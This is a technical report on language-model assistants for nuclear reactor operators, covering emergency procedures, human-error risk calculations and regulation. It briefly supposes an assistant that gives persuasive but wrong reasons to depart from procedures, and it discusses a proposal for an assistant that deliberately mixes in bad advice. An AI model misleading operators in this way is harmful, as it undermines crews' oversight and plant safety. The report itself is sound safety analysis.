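| *Caution: refill a dry steam generator slowly. Cold water can damage hot metal.* | |
| Check that total auxiliary feedwater flow is above the minimum. | Start pumps and open valves by hand. If flow is still too low **and** the level is low in all steam generators, go to the procedure for loss of heat sink. |

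The crew uses the right-hand column only if the plant does not respond as expected. The step works equally well for a failed pump and a closed valve. Engineers also base such procedures on accident calculations. After Three Mile Island, the NRC called for its own analyses of selected accidents to check the methods reactor vendors used to generate emergency procedures.

### Who may depart from a procedure, and who may change it

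In an emergency, paragraph (x) of the federal rule 10 CFR 50.54 allows American nuclear plants to take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or a technical specification (one of the operating limits in the licence). They may do so only if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires approval beforehand from at least a licensed senior operator, as the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* confirms. The rule does not mention procedures, but technical specifications normally require a plant to implement its emergency procedures, so a crew that abandons an emergency procedure may need the same approval.

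Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, has almost the same test, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*. The rule lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve the departure at some plants.

A language model has no licence and cannot approve anything, but it could affect the decision because the test depends on what is "immediately apparent". A model that lists options within seconds might reveal a permitted action the crew had missed, which would remove the grounds for a departure. It might also give a persuasive but wrong reason to depart.

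Permanent changes to procedures go through review. In *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, Ulrich, Folk and colleagues note that federal quality rules require plants to control how they review, approve and distribute procedures and any changes to them. They converted three paper procedures into digital ones for a microreactor test facility at Idaho National Laboratory, and found that the usual review may miss an edit to the branching logic if the reviewer reads only the text. Such an edit can change what the operator does while the displayed words stay much the same. They recommend a fixed, printable version that shows edits to both the text and the logic. If a model rewords a step each time someone asks, reviewers have no fixed version to approve.

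Operators could use a model to find the right procedure, track their place and the conditions in it, paraphrase or summarise its steps, or write new steps where no procedure applies. Crews still read the approved text when the model only finds the procedure or tracks their place. They may read a summary instead of that text, and no approved text exists for new steps.

### Finding the right procedure

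Choosing the right procedure is hardest while the reactor is still running, because a large plant has many abnormal operating procedures for this stage and the disturbances they cover have overlapping symptoms. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a display that lists several candidate procedures with a confidence level for each. The display compares each procedure's entry conditions with live readings, flags suspect sensors and estimates the time left before an automatic shutdown. The AI behind it classifies faults and need not be a language model. Cho and Lee describe a design and do not report a trial with operators.

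Comparing entry conditions with plant readings is more useful than the confidence level. Suppose a feedwater valve sticks and the assistant proposes the procedure for a failed level sensor. If the entry condition is that one level channel disagrees with the others, the crew can see that all three channels agree and reject the proposal. This check works only if the display takes the condition from the approved procedure. A language model that generates the condition itself could propose the wrong procedure and also misstate its entry condition, making the procedure appear to apply.

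Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, and that faulty instruments can cause wrong diagnoses. Hyun-Chul Lee (2026), in *Human System Interface Design Considerations for Adding an Operator Support System*, therefore wants designers to specify which events a support system can diagnose. Specifying these events is easier for software with a fixed list of faults than for a chatbot.

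### Keeping place and checking conditions

Computer-based procedures already keep track of steps without a language model, and operators' experience with them is the best available guide to this use. The industry standard IEEE 1786 distinguishes three types. Type 1 displays the text on a screen. Type 2 adds live plant data and checks whether a step's conditions hold. Type 3 also includes controls, so the operator can act on the plant from within the procedure, and it may run some sequences automatically.

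Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, tested all three types on Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator. They randomly assigned 27 people, most of them interns without nuclear experience, to use one type each. Everyone started up the reactor three times and dealt with a loss of feedwater three times.

| Average result | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
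|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from start-up runs | $35,072 | $124,141 | $85,608 |
| Actions taken after loss of feedwater | 54.3 | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| Mental workload (out of 10) | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 |
| Situation awareness, both scenarios | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 |

Type 3 users had the lowest workload, but during start-up they were significantly less aware of the situation than Type 2 users. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the "sweet spot", partly because its users shut the reactor down least often. That count is hard to interpret because it covers both scenarios, and in one of them, the loss of feedwater, shutting down was the correct response. The analysis also treats three runs by the same person as independent results, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment gives some support for showing live data beside the text, but it did not examine what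 happens when the software evaluates a condition wrongly.

Researchers at Halden studied how people respond to errors in a procedure system like the one for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) reports that participants noticed when the software showed a red cross for a condition the plant met, but not when it showed a green tick for a condition the plant did not meet. A false cross holds up the work and makes people look for the reason, whereas a false tick lets them carry on. An assistant that wrongly reports "conditions met, continue" would therefore be making the more dangerous error.

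The participants who missed the false ticks did not hold operator licences. In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, the crew checked every condition for themselves, as their training required. This is encouraging, but Bye asks how this checking affects their workload. If operators must repeat every check, the software saves them little effort.

*Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) gives a less reassuring account of the AP1000 research. Operators double-checked the steps and still sometimes missed a wrong indication. When the place marker or the whole system failed, some could not remember which step they had reached. The paper also describes four French reactors, in service since the late 1990s, whose software selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. During an incident at Civaux in 1998, the operators chose actions outside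 the selected procedure and lost time working around the system. Observers also saw signs that crews in doubt simply accepted its recommendations. A language model could likewise slow operators who depart from its advice and lead those in doubt to accept it.

More automation does not reliably make the job easier either. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared emergency procedure software that waits for the operator's consent with software that proceeds unless the operator intervenes. The more automatic version sometimes increased workload. In a related experiment with students, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, average time pressure rose from 19 to 28 on a 100-point scale when the software no longer waited for consent, but the students responded faster to a secondary task, in 10.1 seconds instead of 12.5.

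### Procedures that adapt

Halden's researchers are exploring a more flexible design, the adaptive procedure, which changes how much it automates as conditions change. In an early trial described by Fernandes and colleagues, a simple version carried out most of a routine procedure by itself and stopped when a disturbance interfered. Operators liked the automation for long routine sequences but tended to take back control in critical ones. They also found interruptions easier to diagnose when the screen showed them in the context of the procedure.

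At first, most operators followed along on paper to check the software, but they gradually stopped once it had performed as expected. In a second round, operators got to know the software as a group before the test, and nobody used the paper copy during it. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as trust building faster. It also means that operators dropped an independent check within a short trial, in which the software had given them little reason to doubt it.

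The evidence so far is mostly first reactions. Rødsethol, McDonald and Eitrheim tried an electronic procedure tool called HELP with licensed operators in a simulator study of small modular reactors, where one control room may run several units. IFE, which runs the Halden project, listed new work on cooperating with adaptive procedures for its October 2026 meeting. Fernandes and colleagues mention language models only as a possible way to summarise and combine information while operators use a procedure.

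### Summaries and new steps

A summary of a procedure can be dangerous even if every statement in it is true. A model might reduce the feedwater step above to "Restore auxiliary feedwater, and if that fails, go to loss of heat sink." This omits the condition that the level be low in all steam generators, so the crew could go to the wrong procedure while there is still enough water. It also omits the caution, so a crew that later gets a pump running might flood a hot, dry steam generator.

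Emergency procedures have foldout pages with actions that apply throughout, and a model that summarises only the current step would leave them out. Even a change of wording can matter. *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide* recounts how the NRC recommended that each plant have its own guide for the people who write its procedures. Such guides standardise terms and sentence forms, and a model undoes that standardisation when it substitutes a friendlier synonym.

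Showing an explanation beside the approved text carries less risk. Fernandes and colleagues describe a Halden study of a digital tool that displayed a procedure's overall intention and the plant's status in relation to it. A language model could do something similar while keeping the original wording in front of operators.

The most ambitious use of a model is to write new procedure steps. The Korean group had its model write a procedure based on an existing manual. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) proposes language model agents that support decisions in a nuclear emergency. Its simplified plant simulation runs on Pygame, a software library for making video games. Such a simulation may show that agents choose actions in a bad order, but it cannot show that their steps would work in a real reactor.

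If a model drafts a procedure months in advance, engineers can compare it with the accident calculations and crews can try it on a simulator before anyone approves it. A draft written during an accident reaches the senior operator without either check.

### How well can a model follow a long procedure?

No published test appears to have measured how reliably a current language model follows a full set of emergency operating procedures, with their cautions, branches and foldout pages. The closest result is from Cha and colleagues, whose GPT-4o agents scored no higher than 78 percent on a simulated shutdown and restart with 66 actions. The single agent in that test lost track of earlier limits, which would be a serious weakness in a procedure whose cautions apply many steps later.

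Long procedures are demanding because small error rates add up. If a model gets each action right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all n actions right is

P = pⁿ

With 66 actions, a model that is right 99 percent of the time on each action completes the sequence without an error in only 52 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds in 94 percent. To reach 99 percent for the whole sequence, it would need to be right about 99.985 percent of the time on each action. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors are not, and some errors are harmless or easy to correct. Operators can also catch some errors by using the "response not obtained" column, if someone reads the instruments and not just the model's report.

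### When no procedure fits

The case for asking a model is strongest for events that the procedures do not fully cover. Massaiu reviewed three Halden simulator studies and confirmed that crews act on their own initiative while carrying out emergency procedures. According to Bye, in complex scenarios the procedures did not match the state of the plant, and crews lacked detailed guidance. In a typical steam generator tube rupture, the E-0 procedure leads directly to the right procedure, but in the untypical versions some routes to it passed through several other procedures.

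Symptoms can also be ambiguous. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report that followed the reforms after Three Mile Island, concluded that symptom-based procedures could work in theory, but raised the concern that very different accidents may look alike if the crew monitors only a few safety functions. A model that can search the plant's drawings, accident analyses and past events might help the crew tell these accidents apart.

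Deviating from the written steps often works. In another Halden study, 67 percent of the crews' adaptations (deliberate actions that the current step did not call for) had positive consequences. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that operators' engineering expertise is important in such accidents, and they regard procedures as tools for operators rather than a complete account of how to run a plant. But a third of the adaptations did not help, even though the crews were trained and knew the plant.

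The argument against consulting a model in these events is that its advice is hardest to check then. The crew has no approved step to compare it with, and a simulator may not contain the fault. The event may also be unlike anything in the model's training data.

Many control rooms have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who is supposed to give the crew an independent view. Bye reports that in the Halden study the advisor helped in some circumstances but did not improve crews' general performance. This is plausibly because advisors joined in the crew's work and took on tasks from the supervisor. They seemed to have a better overview when they watched by video from another room. A language model could lose its independence in a similar way if it works from the crew's summary of the event and answers only the questions the crew asks.

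Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different kinds of help. The crew can check a model's claim that a pipe connects a spare tank to the feedwater system by looking at the drawing or sending someone to the valve, however strange the accident is. If the model predicts that opening the valve will cool the core in time, nobody may be able to confirm that before acting. The crew can then watch whether the level recovers, as symptom-based procedures have taught them to do, but by then they will have used the water in the tank.

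## How would an assistant change the calculated risk of human error?

A crew with an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time can be more likely to fail than the same crew without one. Whether it is depends heavily on how often the crew follows the wrong advice, and nobody appears to have measured how often licensed nuclear operators do. Risk analysts can include an assistant in their methods for estimating human error, but for now they have to assume values for the most important numbers.

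### Where human error enters the calculation

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a plant will have an accident. Analysts start with a disturbance, list the equipment and human actions that could stop it, and multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in damage. Suppose a reactor loses its normal feedwater once in ten years, and the auxiliary supply then fails one time in 1,000. The crew's last resort is "feed and bleed", in which pumps force water into the reactor and a relief valve lets it out again with the heat. The crew fails to start this one time in 100. With these invented numbers, the path leads to core damage with a frequency of

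0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

or once in a million years. The last factor, 0.01, is the human error probability (HEP). An assistant that doubled it would double the frequency of this path, and one that halved it would halve the frequency.

### SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a simple way to estimate a human error probability (HEP). The analyst starts from a base rate, which the online guide *SPAR-H* gives as 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out a known action, and multiplies it by a number for each of eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the quality of the displays, fitness for duty and work processes. If complexity doubled the chance of a wrong diagnosis and stress doubled it again, the HEP would be 0.04.

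An analyst could account for an assistant by adjusting the existing factors for displays, procedures or complexity. *Report 5*, an online summary of how human reliability analysis (HRA) methods deal with AI advice, suggests adding factors for the AI's reliability and for how well operators' trust matches it. Both approaches give a multiplier for the assistant's average effect, although an assistant makes errors less likely when it is right and more likely when it is wrong. SPAR-H, an HRA method, also has an adjustment for an earlier failure by the same crew. According to *Report 5*, this adjustment can't handle the earlier action, the AI's advice and the operator's response together.

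### IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC developed a more detailed method, which it describes in NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). It divides the crew's work into five functions, each of which can fail. For the stuck feedwater valve, they might be:

- detection: noticing that the feed flow is low
- understanding: working out that the valve has stuck
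- decisionmaking: choosing to take manual control
- action execution: moving the valve
- interteam coordination: arranging for field operators to inspect the valve.

The analyst gives each function a base error probability, which depends on how complete and reliable the information is, how familiar the situation is and how complex the task is. Seventeen other factors, such as training and fatigue, can then raise it. The overall HEP is

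P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

where P_c is the chance that the crew makes a mistake despite having enough time, and P_t is the chance that time runs out.

An assistant could change several of the base values. These are some that the NRC gives for understanding:

| Situation | Base error probability |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer messages to interpret | 0.01 |
| More than 20 messages to interpret | 0.3 |
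| A small part of the key information is missing | 0.05 |
| A key indication is missing | 0.2 |
| Key information is misleading | 0.3 |

Suppose a fault sets off 25 alarms and an assistant condenses them into five messages. The summary is right 95 percent of the time and misleading the rest of the time. Using the NRC's figures, the chance that the crew misunderstands the event falls from 30 percent to about 2.5 percent (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.3). Even an assistant that makes frequent mistakes can therefore greatly help with a task that people do badly. But a model may be right much less than 95 percent of the time in a real alarm flood. The NRC's values are also rough, because its staff had few data and filled gaps by interpolation and judgement. They concern plant information in general, not advice from a language model.

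An assistant also affects the time the crew needs. For control room actions, the NRC describes a way to estimate P_t that, if the available time is fixed, comes down to

P_t = 1 − Φ[ln(T_available / T_required) / 0.28]

where T_required is the median time the crew needs and Φ gives the share of the normal curve below a value. A crew that has 30 minutes and typically needs 20 runs out of time in about 7 percent of cases. If an assistant saves five minutes, the figure drops below 1 percent, and if reading its answers costs two minutes, it rises to 13 percent.

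*Report 5* would put failures to reconcile the operator's and the AI's views under a "teamwork" function. IDHEAS-ECA has no function by that name, and the NRC limits interteam coordination to interactions between separate teams, such as the control room crew and field operators. An assistant that the crew consults in the control room fits better under detection, understanding and decisionmaking. The tables for those functions give the probability of failure when information is misleading, but the analyst needs another source for how often the assistant gives misleading information.

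### ATHEANA

Analysts use ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) to look for situations in which a sensible crew would do the wrong thing. The NRC (2000) calls these error-forcing contexts. One of its cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators overlooked for a long time that the coolant was partly steam, despite numerous symptoms. Their high water-level reading made it seem right to cut back the emergency water supply.

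*ATHEANA*, another online guide, treats AI advice as a new kind of error-forcing context. Suppose a technician recalibrated a level sensor yesterday, and today the feedwater valve sticks. The assistant retrieves the work order and wrongly attributes the low reading to the calibration. The crew finds this convincing because they remember the technician's visit. An analyst who looked only at the assistant's average accuracy would miss this case.

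ATHEANA is better at finding such cases than at giving them a probability. In 1999 an NRC advisory committee praised the qualitative part but wrote that the quantitative part "still needs significant development". The NRC later published a guide to both parts, but the probabilities come from expert judgement, and experts have little experience of crews that use language models.

Bye expects most modern methods to remain usable with AI because they start from what the human does rather than the technology. *Report 5* concludes that all three methods need extending. Bye is right that the methods can already describe an operator who acts on bad information. But they do not include the probability that the advice is bad, so the analyst has to add that probability to the PRA.

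### Four branches

*PSA Integration*, another of the online guides, proposes adding the assistant to the event tree, a diagram of the possible paths of an accident. This creates four branches, because the assistant's advice can be right or wrong and the crew can follow it or not.

The numbers in this example are invented. Without an assistant, the crew's human error probability (HEP) is 0.01. The assistant's advice is right 95 percent of the time, and the crew follows 90 percent of the right advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice.

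| Branch | Share of events | Chance of failure | Contribution to HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 85.5% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Right advice, not followed | 9.5% | 0.011 | 0.0010 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 1% | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Wrong advice, not followed | 4% | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0127 |

When the advice is right, the crew's average error probability is 0.002, a fifth of what it was without the assistant. When the advice is wrong and the crew follows it, the crew always fails. If the crew rejects wrong advice, it still fails 2 percent of the time, because it has lost time considering the advice. The overall error probability is 0.0127, so the crew would be better off without the assistant.

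Nearly four fifths of that total comes from wrong advice that the crew follows, although this happens in only one event in 100. Making the right advice more useful would not solve the problem, because the total would still be 0.0108 even if the crew never failed after right advice. In SPAR-H, the assistant would appear as a multiplier of 1.27, which does not show that the crew is five times less likely to fail than without the assistant when the advice is right and about 22 times more likely when it is wrong.

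The general formula is

P = a·r + (1 − a)[f + (1 − f)w]

where a is the share of advice that is right, r the error probability with right advice, f the share of wrong advice that the crew follows, and w the error probability after rejecting wrong advice. Setting P to 0.01 and solving for f gives the break-even point. The crew does better with this assistant only if it follows less than about 14.5 percent of the wrong advice.

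*PSA Integration* identifies the AI's reliability and the crew's automation bias as the two largest sources of uncertainty, and recommends pessimistic values for both until data are available. The next table varies both and keeps the other invented numbers the same. Its rates of following wrong advice range from close to the pathology experts' rate up to the rate for Skitka's students, though the two studies counted errors differently.

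| Advice is right | Crew follows 7% of wrong advice | Follows 20% | Follows 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| 95% | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| 99% | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

At 99 percent accuracy, the assistant helps even a crew that follows most of its wrong advice. But the accuracy has to hold for the kind of event the PRA describes, and showing that would take about 300 error-free trials of that event.

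### When the crew and the model make the same mistake

In these calculations, the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the crew alone would have succeeded or failed. In reality, the model and the crew often rely on the same instruments, so they may be wrong together, which analysts call dependence.

Suppose a crew working alone would misdiagnose one event in 100, and the model five in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in one event in 2,000. But if a faulty pressure sensor causes half of the crew's mistakes and also misleads the model, both are wrong in about one event in 190, or ten times as often. In those events the model confirms the crew's mistake, and the crew may take its agreement as independent evidence. A more capable model would help only if it compared the pressure reading with other measurements.

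The worked example can also show how much a supervisor's check helps. The 20 percent can represent how often a single operator follows wrong advice before a supervisor checks the diagnosis. A supervisor who works from the panels might miss the mistake 10 percent of the time. The crew then follows only 2 percent of the wrong advice, and the HEP falls to 0.0039. If the supervisor has read the same advice and therefore misses the mistake 80 percent of the time, the crew follows 16 percent, and the HEP is 0.0107, which is still slightly higher than with no assistant, despite the added check.

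*PSA Integration* places the right level of operator-AI dependence between "zero" and "complete". For the supervisor's check, that range would correspond to values from 0.0039 to 0.0127, which include both a large benefit and clear harm.

Existing formulas for dependence mostly concern one human failure that follows another. In Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, a Korean method, the chance of a second failure after a first is

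P(B|A) = [T + (S + C)R] × K + P(B) × E

T is the chance that the first failure leaves too little time for the second action. S measures how similar the two paths through the procedures are. C is 0.5 if the same alarm or indicator cues both actions and no new one appears, and 0 otherwise. R is lower if the crew has time to recover, and E is higher if the first failure makes the second task harder. K is 1 if the same crew handles both actions and 0 if a different crew does.

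If a crew has just failed one action and the next relies on the same cue, an HEP that would normally be 0.01 rises to 0.51, assuming no other penalty and no time to recover. If a new crew performs the second action, K is 0 and the HEP goes back to 0.01. This is reasonable if the new crew brings a fresh view. But if both crews use an assistant that gives the same wrong diagnosis, their errors are connected in a way the formula doesn't include.

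### Estimating the risk live

Some researchers want software to calculate the HEP continuously during operation and use it to limit what an assistant may do. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, published such a design in April. It works in five steps:

1. A neural network reads live plant data and identifies the event.
2. Another program finds the relevant procedure and converts it into a sequence of screens and clicks.
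3. A simulation of human thinking estimates how long the operator will need, how high the workload is and where the operator may get confused. This gives P_t.
4. A language model assesses conditions such as stress and complexity with the help of IDHEAS-ECA, which gives P_c.
5. An approval gate combines these results into a single risk. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the system can only make a suggestion with an explanation, and the operator has to approve it.

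The gate requires the operator's approval when it calculates that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when that approval is least reliable. Its designers do not discuss this weakness. The gate's listed inputs describe the operator and the task, but do not include the probability that the advice is wrong. The live estimate therefore omits the two largest unknowns in the four-branch model, how often the advice is wrong and how often operators follow wrong advice.

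Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using a procedure for shutting down the reactor. They report recruiting three graduate students for sessions of 20 to 40 minutes and collecting about three hours of data. Three people at 40 minutes each would produce only two hours. A later passage mentions six participants, which would fit the total better.

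Xiao and colleagues compared the predicted times with records of mouse movements and the predicted workload with questionnaires, and report close agreement on both. This supports using the system to predict how long a task takes students and how demanding they find it. It does not show that the human error probabilities (HEPs) are right, because the researchers report no observed error rate to compare them with. The students also marked each action on a card before and after doing it, which eliminated skipped steps.

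According to the abstract, the experiment also showed that the system can restrain unsafe recommendations, but the results include no test in which the gate stopped a wrong recommendation from the system. Licensed crews did not take part, though Xiao and colleagues plan long simulator trials with working crews.

The language model's risk assessment can take up to 150 seconds. That is acceptable in a planned shutdown, but in a fast disturbance the situation would change before the estimate was ready.

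There is also some evidence that a language model may misapply the risk method. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write two accident scenarios and analyse them with IDHEAS-ECA. Two experts in the method found the scenarios' human failures plausible, but the model had skipped the timeline and the task analysis, and had split up actions that belong together. It also named the "dominant" failure modes without calculating any probabilities, and wrote "teamwork" where the method uses "interteam coordination". Newer models may do better, and the NuHF-Claw system gives its model a database of human error. But an operator who saw only the resulting HEP could not tell whether the model had done the analysis properly.

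### The data on operators

Analysts have data on unaided crews. The NRC collects results from operators' simulator training in a database called SACADA, which records whether a crew's performance was satisfactory. The Halden project runs experiments with crews, and the NRC has studied common control room tasks with novices and formerly licensed operators. In Kim and colleagues' data from Korean full-scope simulators, crews misread a simple value about once in 9,000 times, but made mistakes in diagnosis about once in 460 and in moving to another procedure about once in 180. These rates suggest that helping crews diagnose problems and find the right procedure would be more useful than helping them read instruments.

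EMBRACE also has a factor for computer-based procedures, which can double or triple an error rate if the support is poor. No comparable factor is based on measurements of crews using a language model. *Human Reliability Analysis*, another of the online guides, calls all current numbers for such crews illustrative because nobody has measured their error rates in nuclear operation. *Report 5* also says that no such data were known as of April 2026. Where the NRC has evidence that a factor matters but no error rates for it, IDHEAS-ECA raises the HEP by 10 or 20 percent as a placeholder. That increase would be far too small for wrong advice, which raises the HEP about 22-fold in the worked example.

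To fill in the four branches, researchers would have to record how often licensed crews follow right and wrong advice, how often they fail in each case, and how they perform in the same events without an assistant. They would need roughly 200 instances of wrong advice to distinguish a 20 percent rate of following it from the 14.5 percent break-even point. If the assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time, that would take about 4,000 simulated events, so the researchers would have to plant errors. If they plant too many, crews will become more suspicious than they would be at work, and the measured rate of following wrong advice will be too low.

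Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea", an assistant that deliberately mixes good and bad advice to keep operators alert. In a working control room, this would add wrong advice to the branch that already accounts for most of the failures. But operators could use such an assistant in a training simulator to practice rejecting wrong advice, and the plant could record how often they do.

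## What do regulators and standards allow?

Few of the binding rules for control rooms mention language models. Most regulate equipment according to its effect on the plant, and staff according to their qualifications. A plant can therefore give its staff a document search tool with little outside review, but it would need approval before letting a model operate safety equipment. Tools that diagnose faults or recommend actions fall between these two cases, and regulators have written much less about them.

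| Text | Binding? | Language models | Roles on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulations | Yes | Not named | Finding documents is mostly open; advice depends on its effect on safety; carrying out actions needs review |
| IAEA report on deploying AI (2025) | No | Named as a recent development | No power to permit or forbid any |
| Joint guidance from cyber agencies (2025) | No | Named, with a warning about safety decisions | Discourages safety decisions and unsupervised action |
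| North American grid security standards | Yes | Not named | Depends on how fast the tool could affect the grid |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Only through laws, contracts and regulators' expectations | Not named | In practice, keep a model out of the protection system |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not named in the infrastructure category | Strict duties if the tool is a safety component |

### Changing a nuclear plant without asking the NRC

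American nuclear plants change their equipment and procedures all the time, and the NRC does not approve each change in advance. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, the plant itself works out whether it needs permission and keeps a record for inspectors. For a new assistant, its engineers would in outline ask four questions:

1. Does the assistant change the plant or its procedures as the final safety analysis report describes them? (The licence rests on this report.)
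2. If so, could the change harm a safety function, or the way operators perform or control it?
3. If so, does it meet any of eight criteria? One is a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction. Another is the possibility of a new type of accident.
4. Does it require a change to the technical specifications?

If the answer to the third or fourth question is yes, the plant has to apply for a licence amendment.

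A search tool such as NIVA should normally need no review beyond the first question, because the plant and its procedures stay the same. The review might also end there for an assistant that diagnoses the stuck feedwater valve on a separate screen, as long as the crew still compares the level channels and follows the approved procedure. The engineers would have to go on to the later questions if the plant relied on the assistant, for example by rewriting an emergency procedure so that the crew consults the model, removing an alarm display because the model summarises the alarms, or assuming in its safety analysis that the crew will diagnose faults faster.

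Software that moved the valve itself would be subject to further rules. Only licensed operators may manipulate controls that directly affect the reactor's power, and anyone who works equipment that affects it indirectly needs a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. Plants do have automatic controllers, but those are part of a design that the NRC has licensed. A separate cyber security rule requires plants to protect computers connected with safety, security and emergency functions, so a plant must also ensure that an assistant reading live data doesn't give attackers a way into them.

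The 50.59 test suits equipment better than advice. Under the industry's guidance for applying it, an increase in a component's failure probability is more than minimal if the probability more than doubles. In the worked example with four branches, the assistant raised the crew's error probability by 27 percent. The threshold does not strictly apply to a crew, which is not a component, but an engineer who used it anyway would accept an assistant that makes the crew more likely to err.

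Language models may also help write the assessments. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a talk by a Nuclearn speaker at a September 2025 workshop on how AI is transforming "50.59 applicability".

### The NRC's view of its own rules

In June 2023 the NRC began reviewing whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides were adequate for AI. It describes the framework as "generally sufficient" in light of the results, published in October 2024, but says more guidance may help in targeted areas. The NRC kept that description when it last reviewed the web page, on 5 November 2026. The page now calls all AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order of 29 September, which the NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains. The new term does not imply that the rules have changed.

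*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the assessment found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. One category, "implied manual actions", covers guides that assume a human operator will act, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Others cover software for critical applications, training and human factors, and test programmes that may omit AI. Existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps.

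An NRC working group then compared nine ways to respond. It preferred the five that would produce new guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a universal regulatory guide on AI. It considered the other four less desirable: revising the old guides one by one, relying on industry standards, writing new regulations, and changing nothing. Dennis, a data scientist who worked on the project, had said in February 2025 that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). In slides from that September, he added that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

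The NRC does not appear to have issued guidance since then on language models that advise operators. Its symposium on 12 March 2026 had talks on NIVA, the safety of machine learning and AI in engineering work, but no title mentioned a control room assistant. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* introduces the agency's strategic plan for 2026, which concerns the NRC's own use of AI.

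The most relevant recent work is about software that monitors the condition of equipment. In a report from February 2026, the NRC explored how to match the amount of scrutiny to the risk, using four factors:

- how important the monitored equipment is to safety
- whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts
- what happens if it fails, for example whether someone takes an incorrect action
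- whether the technology is proven or new.

A language model that diagnosed faults in an auxiliary feedwater pump would need close scrutiny on all four, while one that summarised readings from a pump with no safety role would need it only on the last. The method would need little change to cover copilots, but the NRC developed it for condition monitoring. In May 2026 the agency was still collecting information from industry for future guidance "as needed", according to NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026).

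The NRC's 2023 strategic plan also outlines levels of autonomy for AI in general, from a machine that helps a person decide to one that decides with no human involvement. A copilot belongs in the lower half of the range. The NRC calls the levels "notional", and they carry no requirements.

### A rehearsal with PRO-AID

The NRC has tried out what a review might involve, using Argonne's PRO-AID, the program that found the faulty thermocouple. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how Argonne wrote a mock application to use PRO-AID to monitor a system that purifies liquid sodium, and how Sandia National Laboratories assessed it as a regulator might.

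Sandia's reviewers first assessed whether the application was ready for review, based on five qualities: performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability. Each has four levels. For transparency, these range from a black box to an accurate mental model of how the system works. The reviewers then examined how the application affected the safety of the whole system and sent Argonne requests for more information about how accuracy varied with each input, what happened after a faulty sensor was removed, how the developers had set the threshold for detecting a fault, and how the tool would fit in with maintenance procedures.

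PRO-AID relies on physical equations, so its developers could answer such questions better than most. The slides do not cover the GPT-4 layer, and a reviewer of that layer would also have to ask how its answers change with the operator's wording.

Vilim and colleagues conclude that a regulator should base the accuracy it requires on how the AI affects the safety of the system. They leave the method for calculating that accuracy to future research, so the exercise did not produce a specific threshold. They also warn that the best-performing model may not give the safest system. The same team presented a draft of the full report at the March symposium.

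### Nuclear regulators in other countries

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in September 2024. MeriTalk reports that the principles include continuous monitoring, a modular approach, sound data and clear documentation. The regulators acknowledge that the speed of AI development conflicts with the industry's slow, methodical approach to change. The principles are considerations for developers and are not binding. In Britain, the site licence requires the operator to justify a modification in proportion to its importance for safety. A British operator would have to make its own case for a copilot, because no rule permits or forbids one.

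RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, brings regulators and industry together to work through safety cases for AI before real ones arrive. Its first exercise was a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants saw considerable value in this use but found it hard to justify technically. They concluded that explainable AI is not enough for uses with more serious consequences.

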